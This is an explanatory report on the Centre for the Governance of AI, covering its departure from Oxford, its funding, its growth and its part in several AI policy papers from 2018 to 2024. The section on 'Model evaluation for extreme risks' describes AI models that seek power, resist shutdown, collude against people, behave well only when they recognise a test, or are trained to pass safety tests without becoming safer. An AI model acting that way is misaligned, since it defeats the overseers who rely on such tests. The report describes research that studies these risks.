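# The Centre for the Governance of AI and the papers it wrote with AI companies and universities, 2018 to 2024

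## What GovAI is and how it left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study how governments and companies should handle increasingly capable artificial intelligence, train people for careers in that field, and advise decision-makers. It began as a research group at Yale University in 2016, became a centre at the University of Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021.

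Between 2018 and 2024, GovAI's staff, former staff and affiliates led or helped to assemble several widely read policy papers, which company employees and academics signed together. Some of the signatories worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments were drafting their first rules for such models in the same years. Knowing what kind of organisation GovAI was at the time is the first step in answering three separate questions: who organised the papers, who paid for the work, and whether one research community gained too much say in those rules.

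### From Yale to the Future of Humanity Institute

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016. He moved to Oxford the next year and set up the Governance of AI Program. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) succeeded it in 2018. GovAI now says it was founded at Yale in 2016, although its name dates from 2018.

At Oxford, GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, above all the risk of extinction. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, ranks it among the "quirkiest and most ambitious" academic institutes in the world. FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which was an odd place for a team that wanted to write about export controls and arms races. The FHI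 researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Dafoe's programme eventually became the institute's largest team. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

Effective altruism, which recurs throughout GovAI's history, is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many of its members support work on global poverty or animal welfare, but others give priority to risks from advanced AI because they think an AI catastrophe could affect everyone alive and all later generations. The Future of Humanity Institute says it helped effective altruism get started.

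Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Sandberg records that it became FHI's most important funder. It has supported GovAI since GovAI left Oxford, and has also paid to build the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) records a grant towards the cost of making that community-building centre independent.

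### Why GovAI left

In 2021 DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not also hold a university appointment. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on this dual appointment, so the group had to choose between losing its director and losing that status. It left Oxford and became an independent non-profit.

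That was GovAI's own explanation at the time. The group had already considered becoming a non-profit, because it expected less administration and more freedom to start new activities. Most of its wider membership worked outside Oxford, at other universities, companies and think tanks.

Sandberg says instead that the team left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. FHI's staff certainly felt these restrictions. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Sandberg also reports that administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the effort it had taken to get one small approved grant into FHI's account.

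The two accounts are compatible, since bureaucracy explains why independence was attractive and the DeepMind post explains why it happened in 2021. GovAI's statement deserves more weight on the immediate cause, because the people who made the decision issued it at the time. Sandberg wrote three years later, in a history that he says "will not be unbiased, nor complete". However, both accounts come from people on the same side of the dispute with the faculty.

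Dafoe became president of the new organisation while running DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in the original Yale group, took over daily leadership. A reader of the first announcement pointed out a possible conflict of interest, since GovAI's research agenda included how a state might take control of AI companies and one of its leaders would now be working for such a company. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would step aside from the decision in question, and that it wanted a board on which no single sector (industry, government or academia) had a majority. Dafoe left the board in 2024 but remains an affiliate. GovAI's *Team* page lists his present post as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind.

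### Three years under a sponsor

GovAI says on its website that it left Oxford to become an independent non-profit with American charitable status. It became legally independent three years after leaving. When it relaunched after the exit, it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship". A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes a project into its own legal entity, so that the project can receive donations and employ people without first setting up its own charity.

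The sponsoring charity later renamed itself Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). By then its other projects included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income; and the Centre for Effective Altruism itself. GovAI shared Trajan House, a building in Oxford, with the charity and what was left of FHI.

The sponsor formally had a good deal of control over GovAI. A board of trustees governed the charity, and one trustee, Tasha McCauley, also sat on GovAI's board, which had only an advisory role until 2024. In practice, the trustees delegated day-to-day operations to the charity's chief executive and each project's director, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). Nothing in the accounts suggests that the trustees chose GovAI's research topics. Still, GovAI was legally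 a project of an effective altruism charity when the large cross-sector papers of 2023 and early 2024 appeared (those with both company employees and people from universities or non-profits among their authors). GovAI's short history of itself does not mention that it was part of the charity.

The arrangement ended because the trustees of the sponsor, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), decided in November 2023 to turn every project into a separate body and eventually wind the charity down. GovAI would therefore have needed a new legal home even if it had wanted to stay. One of the charity's funders had been the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry the following month and found in May 2024 that the trustees had met their legal duties. The trustees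 said the decision to close would best serve the charity's purposes, and the charity does not present the FTX affair as the cause.

GovAI completed the separation on 15 November 2024. It now consists of an American non-profit and a British company that the non-profit wholly controls. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the advisory board became a board of directors with legal responsibility for the organisation. In April 2025 the British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, where GovAI expected to find more recruits and be closer to policymakers.

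### What GovAI does

GovAI publishes research on a wide range of topics. A 2025 report by Luca Righetti tried to estimate real-world danger from the results of laboratory tests on AI systems. Righetti assumed that the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza rose by ten percentage points with AI, and that AI helped them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti based the estimate on historical cases and expert judgement, and the specialists and forecasters who reviewed it gave similar central estimates with wide uncertainty.

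Other work has little to do with catastrophe. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates with that of one in the United States and found them similar, which suggests that American firms have reasons other than cost for building in the Gulf. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes both studies, along with research on AI and legal work, labour markets and the rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision).

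The second activity is training. Fellows spend three months on a supervised project, and research scholars stay for a year. By GovAI's count, about 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. One track is for people who do not want to be researchers. GovAI says some past projects on that track came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and from Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI.

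GovAI's third line of work, direct advice, is the hardest to observe. Its researchers comment on frontier labs' safety frameworks, in which each company sets out what level of danger in a model it would treat as unacceptable and how it will stay below that level. Staff have gone on secondment to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In November 2024 GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers. GovAI also writes analysis on request for governments and companies and does not publish all of it, so judging its influence by its published papers misses some of its work.

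### How large it has become

GovAI was a small organisation when most of the cross-sector papers came out, much smaller than it is now. The table combines figures from GovAI's two annual reports with its statements from 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year end | about 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 people listed in November |
| Spending | no figure given | $6.07 million | $11.9 million | no figure yet |
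| Three-month fellows | about 24 | 36 | 81 | more than 100 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 | nearly 20,000 |

The 60 people on the team page in November 2026 include 17 in visiting posts, and the 60 may not all work full time. The page lists another 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, most of whom have their main job elsewhere. For 2025, GovAI gives two totals for fellows in the same report, 74 and 81. The higher total matches its statement that the number rose by 125% from 36. Research effort did not double along with the budget, since premises and equipment account for roughly 30% of the increase. They took about a tenth of spending in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025, when GovAI was fitting out the London office.

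GovAI's newest growth is in the United States. *Head of US Policy*, a GovAI job advertisement from July 2026, says the American policy team has six researchers and mentions expanding it, potentially to dozens of staff. GovAI has also begun offering one-year salaried posts to people who want to found organisations in AI governance and safety, with $150,000 in starting money from partner funders.

### What would count as outsized influence

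In the same advertisement GovAI says that its staff should act as "honest brokers", meaning advisers who supply unbiased analysis and leave the decision to others. Researchers who study social networks use "broker" more narrowly, for a person or organisation that connects groups which would otherwise have little contact. A body that brings together lab employees, academics and officials is a broker in this sense, whether or not its advice is impartial. This role gives it some power, because it helps decide whom to invite and what they discuss.

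An epistemic community is larger than a broker. The political scientist Peter Haas, who popularised the term in 1992, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Haas argued that governments turn to such networks when they face technical questions they cannot answer alone, and that a network's ideas take hold as its members enter official posts. The term implies no wrongdoing. Haas applied it, for example, to the scientists who pressed for controls on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

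Experts are expected to have some influence, so influence alone proves little. A group's influence is outsized when it affects the policy agenda more than its share of the relevant expertise would explain and other groups with relevant knowledge are shut out. A group may have supplied a large part of the early ideas about governing advanced AI simply because very few people worked on the subject in 2018. GovAI's share of the expertise also depends on the policy question. GovAI and the frontier labs hold a considerable part of the existing knowledge about how to test powerful models for dangerous abilities. GovAI has a smaller share of the expertise on how AI should enter workplaces, courts and welfare offices, where labour economists, civil rights lawyers and many others also have a claim to be heard.

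The papers list their authors and often identify who coordinated the work. Shared authors, job moves and board seats show ties between people, but not how anyone used them. Grant records show who paid, but seldom what the funder asked for. Laws and policy documents can be compared with earlier proposals, though both may have drawn on a common source. Interviews and journalism reveal the most about private dealings, but depend heavily on who agreed to talk.

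## Who organised the papers of 2018 to 2021

A paper's title page lists who signed it and where they worked, and footnotes and appendices sometimes add who called the first meeting and who wrote the draft. This is the most direct evidence of how company employees and academics came to write together, because the organisers recorded it at the time. It does not show who chose the question, who turned down an invitation or who never received one, and a long list of names can include people who did very little.

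Three papers matter most in these years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments could use AI to do harm. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for outsiders to check AI companies' claims about their systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) called for a new research field on helping people and machines to cooperate.

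GovAI's involvement in each paper can be graded at three levels. It led a paper if its people brought the authors together and did most of the drafting. It brokered a paper if it connected people from different sectors who then shared the work. It joined a paper if its people contributed but others had organised it.

| Paper | Authors | At FHI | Largest company group | GovAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
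| Malicious use, February 2018 | 26 | 7 | 3 at OpenAI | led, jointly with Cambridge |
| Trustworthy AI, April 2020 | 59 | 5 | 10 at OpenAI | joined |
| Cooperative AI, December 2020 | 8 | 1 | 7 at DeepMind | brokered |

The FHI column counts everyone who gave the Future of Humanity Institute as an employer, so these are not counts of GovAI's own people.

### The malicious use report

On 19 and 20 February 2017 FHI hosted a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of FHI chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at Cambridge. The two institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law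 enforcement.

The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, emphasising risks that few people had studied. Participants then split into groups to work through possible attacks and then possible defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day. They agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible, so that the report could focus on those. Everyone spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The appendix therefore explains how the organisers chose their priorities, but not who argued for what or how the vote split.

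Brundage and colleagues name 36 participants. Eight gave FHI as an employer and three gave DeepMind, including one who worked at both. Two were from OpenAI, one was from Google and one was from Microsoft. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts.

Sixteen workshop participants became authors, along with ten people who had not attended. None of the five participants from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft became an author, although the report thanks two of them for comments or conversations. The report gives no reason for their absence, but they may have been too busy, disagreed with the text or needed an employer's permission. OpenAI is therefore the only frontier lab on the title page, even though DeepMind had more people at the workshop.

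The 26 authors appear in order of contribution, with Brundage first and Avin second. Seven worked at FHI, four at Avin's institute in Cambridge and three at OpenAI. One worked for Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group and a cybersecurity company. The authors write that many disagreements remained among them.

GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists the paper among its own research and describes it as "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI". The evidence mostly supports this. The first author worked at FHI, FHI hosted the workshop, and more authors came from FHI than from any other institution. However, "GovAI/FHI" obscures a difference between the two, since the workshop took place before GovAI had its name and the list of participants still gives Dafoe's employer as Yale. The description also leaves out Cambridge, which supplied a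 co-chair, a second corresponding author and two of the three organising institutes. "Led" is the right grade if it refers to the Oxford group from which GovAI grew and Cambridge shares the credit.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate harm from technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers might neglect safety. It forecast that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, allow new kinds of attack, and make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

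They divided the threats into three domains. In digital security, their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message to suit a particular victim. This takes work, so attackers normally choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. AI could write convincing messages in bulk. In physical security, they worried about drone attacks, including swarms too large for people to steer, and about attackers causing driverless cars to crash. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, which they thought most worrying under authoritarian governments but also a threat to honest debate in democracies. They expected defenders to do well where a solution was visible, cheap and in the interest of those who had to adopt it. Protecting people from manipulation seemed to them much harder than protecting computers.

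Their four recommendations were general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience, such as computer security. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion. The advice to policymakers would have given a larger role to people much like the authors, although wider participation would also have brought in others.

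The most controversial ideas concerned publication. AI researchers were used to publishing their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons, as people who find software flaws already did. One option was to assess the risks before publication. Researchers would consider what might happen if everyone had a given capability, such as software that copies a particular person's voice, which would help fraudsters and propagandists. They would then decide how much to release, from a vague description to a trained model with instructions. The less they released, the more skill and computing power an imitator would need. A second option, central access licensing, would let customers use a system on its owner's computers, under terms and conditions, without receiving the code. Brundage and colleagues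 also suggested sharing sensitive results only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics.

Companies have a commercial reason to like such arrangements, since secrecy also keeps out competitors. The report warned against using misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who restricted publication to explain why in public. It presented the options as questions for research, and doubted that limits on the spread of code could stop determined attackers. The report is therefore hard to read as a plan by OpenAI to justify secrecy, although it did give frontier labs a respectable argument for keeping their models private.

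According to GovAI, more than 50 news outlets covered the report, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Some of its ideas reappeared two years later in the report on trustworthy AI. Participants at the Oxford workshop had discussed chips that would stop anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original, so that the number of copies could be controlled. The 2020 report also singled out hardware that could guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

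### A report led from OpenAI and Cambridge

By 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI. In April of that year some of the later authors held a workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI development. Many developers had adopted ethical principles by then, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. The resulting report concentrates on "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be proved wrong and for which people can gather evidence. It gives the example of airline passengers, who trust an aircraft because of inspections, technical standards and laws rather than the manufacturer's advertising.

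Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations under three headings:

- **Institutions:** study how to organise and pay for outside audits; have friendly experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses (red teaming); pay people who discover bias or safety flaws; share more information about incidents.
- **Software:** keep records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did; support research into why systems behave as they do; develop tools that protect the privacy of data used in training.
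- **Hardware:** build security features into AI chips; measure the computing power behind one project in great detail; give academics more computing power so that they can test companies' claims.

One technical recommendation, to measure computing power, could help with oversight. An auditor who knew how much computing power a company had could compare it with the amount the company reported using for its projects. A large gap might reveal undisclosed work. There was no standard way to measure computing power, so the authors asked one or more labs to try measuring it on a single project and advised against a general requirement.

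Most of the ten recommendations are for voluntary action by companies, and none is for new legislation. According to the conclusion, however, regulation will be needed to make developers supply evidence for important claims and to limit uses of AI where safeguards are too weak. OpenAI employees therefore signed a statement in favour of regulation, but it contained no specific rule that a government could have adopted.

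Five people led the report, and the title page lists them as corresponding authors who contributed equally: Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang, who did part of the work while at OpenAI. The other names follow roughly in order of contribution. The five authors at FHI come 14th, 38th, 47th, 49th and 59th, and Dafoe, GovAI's director, is the 49th. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, is 58th.

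In its annual report for 2020, GovAI says that researchers at OpenAI led the work on the paper and that three GovAI researchers and six affiliates were among its 59 authors. That makes nine people, but the title page lists only five at FHI, because several affiliates had their main job elsewhere. AI:FAR, a Cambridge research group on the future of AI, describes the paper on its *Research themes* page as a collaboration between several institutions.

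The same GovAI annual report describes Brundage as an affiliate, so a member of GovAI's wider network did lead the paper. This supports the idea that one circle of people kept leading the papers, but it is little evidence that GovAI as an organisation brought the authors together, since Brundage worked for OpenAI and nothing suggests that GovAI directed the project. The grade concerns the organisation, which took part in this paper without leading it.

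According to an appendix, a white paper written before the workshop identified several aspects of trust, such as audits and secure hardware, and the organisers then invited experts on them. The white paper therefore settled most of the agenda before the guests arrived, but the appendix does not name its authors. The appendix lists 35 attendees without their employers, so it does not show which companies were represented. Ten of the 35 had also attended the Oxford workshop two years earlier.

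The appendix is unusually frank about who was missing. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none were transgender or non-binary. There were too few people of colour, especially women of colour, although many had relevant expertise. The appendix also says the group needed more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics, philosophies and religions. It does not say whether such people were invited but did not take part, or were not considered in time. Elsewhere, the report observes that marginalised communities often suffer the most from AI and have the least power to resist it.

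Fourteen of the 35 people at the San Francisco workshop became authors, and the corresponding authors recruited others with expertise that the workshop had lacked. As a result, 45 of the 59 authors had not attended, including three of the five corresponding authors. Specialists drafted the parts on their own subjects, which others then revised heavily. When outside reviewers pointed to gaps in expertise, the authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims. The reviewers commented on particular parts, and nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole paper.

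The organisers found it difficult to make sure that so many people supported all of the text. A note on the title page says that, apart from the corresponding authors, authorship does not imply endorsement of everything in the report, so the 59 names are not evidence that 59 experts agreed on ten recommendations. OpenAI and two Cambridge institutes did, however, get people from Google, Intel, leading universities and several think tanks to work on a shared document without much help from GovAI.

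### Cooperative AI and its foundation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors instead of 59, and is addressed much more to AI researchers than to governments. Dafoe, the first author, gave GovAI as his employer. The other seven worked at DeepMind, and one of them was also at the University of Waterloo in Canada. GovAI's annual report describes another of the seven, Tantum Collins, as a GovAI affiliate.

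Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argue that most AI research had tried to make individual systems more intelligent and paid too little attention to how well groups solve problems together. In their view, cooperation requires four abilities: understanding what others want and believe, communicating with them, making commitments they can trust, and building institutions such as shared norms or laws.

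A driver waiting for a space in a car park may be blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass, but only if none of them took the space. If the others cannot make a believable promise to leave it, everyone waits. The paper describes similar commitment problems on a much larger scale in preparing for pandemics, when a country may promise to share medical supplies and then break the promise in a crisis.

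They also explain how better cooperation could do harm. Companies can cooperate to fix prices, and criminals can cooperate against everyone else. An AI system that understands people well enough to work with them may also know how to threaten or deceive them. The authors hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate are good on balance. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They add that larger cooperative groups have generally done better than small parasitic ones, both in evolution and in human history. They concede that the argument about cancelling out works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying any. The hypothesis also depends on the gains being widely shared, which is not guaranteed.

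According to the dates in the paper and its appendix, the first draft was written in August 2019. On 4 June 2020 its authors began sending a statement of aims to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. That statement already contained close versions of the four abilities and the main dangers. They published it on 1 September, and the version of the paper prepared for the workshop followed in December. Outside co-organisers therefore joined a project whose main ideas were already in place. The documents do not show whether Dafoe or someone at DeepMind first proposed the project.

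The evidence that GovAI brokered this paper is stronger than the evidence that it led it. Dafoe connected DeepMind's researchers with people who study cooperation between states, and GovAI helped to organise a workshop where both kinds of specialist spoke. GovAI may also have led the paper, since Dafoe is listed first and the authors thank participants in GovAI's seminars for their help. But the paper does not explain the order of its authors, and DeepMind's multi-agent team also gave feedback. Nearly all the authors were DeepMind employees, and they say their review of earlier work leans heavily towards systems with many interacting agents because most of them came from that field.

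In May 2021 Dafoe and five others published a commentary on the subject in *Nature*. Four of the six, as listed by the University of Waterloo, had written the earlier paper, and the other two, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, had commented on it. The commentary announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. That funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement.

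GovAI says on its website that its research on cooperative AI "led to" the Cooperative AI Foundation. The order of events supports this, but the people involved overlapped too much for the foundation to have been a donor's independent response to the paper. An early page of the foundation names Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, who had proposed the field, among its five prospective trustees. They were therefore preparing to oversee the charity that would fund work in the field. Scientific fields often start this way, and the money was for research, with no direct connection to regulation.

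The idea was still current in 2026, when *Aligning AI Teams* cited the 2020 paper, the *Nature* commentary and the foundation's 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI systems. Three of the original eight authors also worked on that report.

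## Who organised the papers of 2023 and 2024

The papers of 2023 and early 2024 made more specific proposals than those of 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments wanted to know what they could require of the companies that build such models.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, explained how developers could test a model for dangerous abilities. In the same month, GovAI published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of experts by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, set out options for national rules, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, compared bodies that countries could set up together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial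 Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, followed in February 2024 and discussed using control of AI chips to govern AI.

The table grades GovAI's part in each work as led, brokered or joined, in the same sense as for the earlier papers.

| Work | Authors | At GovAI | Largest company group | GovAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation, May 2023 | 21 | 2 | 10 at Google DeepMind | joined |
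| Expert survey, May 2023 | 7 | 7 | none | led |
| Frontier AI regulation, July 2023 | 24 | 4 | 4 at OpenAI | led, jointly with OpenAI |
| International institutions, July 2023 | 11 | 1 | 3 at Google DeepMind | joined |
| Computing power, February 2024 | 19 | 4 | 5 at OpenAI | brokered |

The GovAI column counts everyone who gave it as an affiliation, including people who also worked elsewhere.

### Tests for dangerous models

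*Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at frontier labs: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Toby Shevlane of DeepMind, who had earlier worked at GovAI, is the first author, and Dafoe is the last. Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, were the two authors from GovAI.

The acknowledgements list an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, both held in February 2023. Jade Leung of OpenAI organised the workshop with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux, whose employers the paper does not list. GovAI joined this project, but people who had moved from GovAI to DeepMind shaped it more than GovAI itself did.

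A general-purpose model picks up some skills in training that its developers neither chose nor expected. Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model could become good at hacking or deception without anyone intending it. They focused on extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states.

They proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm if someone misused it, or if it had harmful goals of its own. The paper lists nine abilities to look for:

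- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- obtaining or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing other AI systems
- awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is in a test
- spreading copies of itself

DeepMind was already developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread copies of themselves.

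An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do with its abilities. Testers look for signs that it pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against people. This is the harder kind of test, because a model may say it doesn't object to being shut down but resist when it has a real chance to, or behave well only because it recognises the test. The paper suggested trying models in many situations, including traps that tempt them to misbehave, and studying the calculations inside a model as well as its answers.

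"Model evaluation for extreme risks" advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. Anyone who released such a model would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it would behave as intended.

Test results would then affect decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, developers would look for early warnings in smaller models. They would repeat the tests during training and stop training if the results were bad enough. Outside auditors would examine the model before release, and checks would continue afterwards. The paper suggested that governments make outside audits compulsory and make clear that companies should not release models posing extreme risks. Employees of three frontier labs therefore co-wrote proposals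 that would restrict their employers. The paper also urged the labs to educate policymakers and take part in setting standards, which would give the companies influence over the rules.

The paper describes how testing could fail or backfire. Nobody can foresee every route to disaster. Developers might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, which the paper compares to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Someone could use a published set of dangerous tasks to train a harmful model, and a company that learned of a rival's high scores might rush its own release.

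The paper left out harm from models that do important jobs badly, because existing tests suited that problem better. It also left out harm that depends mainly on wider social and economic forces, which tests of a model reveal less about. These limits make sense in a paper about a new kind of test, but they exclude much of what labour economists and civil rights lawyers know about.

### GovAI's survey of experts

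GovAI ran the survey to find out which safety practices already had wide support. It concerned "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. The survey team used the term for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and extended it to Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. All seven authors worked at GovAI, so GovAI clearly led the project. The paper is not cross-sector, because lab employees only answered questions and attended a related workshop.

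Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within them, then experts at those organisations, and added some individuals from elsewhere. They invited 92 people, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They counted 25 respondents from AGI labs, 13 from universities and 13 from think tanks and other non-profits, though people could name more than one sector. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

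On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had the support of 98% of respondents, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and red teaming. The statement with the most disagreement, at 16.2%, was that labs should not release models much more capable than any existing one.

Lab employees gave the highest ratings overall, though not on every subject. The table shows average ratings for some statements on which the groups differed.

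| What AGI labs should do | Labs | Universities | Think tanks and non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an appropriate government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tell people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
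| Average of all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

Lab employees seemed keener than others on scrutiny by researchers and less keen on telling governments in advance about a release. But the groups were small, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues found a significant difference between lab employees and each of the other groups across all the statements together. However, their test treated every rating as a separate observation. They report a statistic of 325,295 for labs against universities, but with 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, it could not have exceeded 325 if each person had counted as one observation. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the difference is less certain than the published significance level suggests.

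The survey is good evidence that people in and close to the labs agreed on a list of precautions, but weak evidence about what AI experts in general thought. The team admitted that its choice of experts was probably biased towards people it knew, and suggested that later surveys include safety engineers, scholars of science and technology, and specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

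The list of respondents supports this. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and two at Open Philanthropy. Eleven of the 33 also signed at least one of the other four works in this group.

The wording also made agreement easier. Few experts would oppose "extensive measures" to assess a model's risks before release, and the team took many of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of practices that had broad support. Respondents suggested another 50 practices, including citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable, openness about the sources of training data, and protection for whistleblowers.

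GovAI offered the results to regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its team described a simple path to regulation, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and governments turn the standards into law. The team meant the survey mainly to help best practices emerge. If rules do develop this way, whoever chooses the best practices has considerable influence over the law, even without speaking to legislators.

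### The case for regulating frontier AI

The title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* marks six of the 24 authors as main contributors and credits all six with convening and with setting the paper's direction. It also credits Anderljung of GovAI and Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI with research and writing. It credits the other three with editing and detailed input: Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Anton Korinek of the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The six are listed alphabetically, so Anderljung's place at the top does not reflect how much he did.

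GovAI led this paper jointly with OpenAI. Anderljung and Korinek, the two corresponding authors, both listed GovAI as an affiliation. GovAI's page for an online discussion it hosted that summer, *Webinar* (2023), names Anderljung and O'Keefe as the lead authors. But two of the three people credited with writing the paper worked at OpenAI, which the proposed rules would cover.

Four of the paper's authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Others came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, universities, think tanks and a law firm. No author came from Anthropic, but Jack Clark, who worked there, is thanked in the acknowledgements.

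Some of the authors later wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that a "broad coalition of experts" had produced the paper. The list of employers supports this. However, a note on the title page says that authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, so the list of 24 names does not show that all of them supported licensing AI companies. The note also says that authorship did not imply endorsement by an author's employer. It counts taking part in a workshop on a draft as a contribution, so some of the other 18 authors may have done little else.

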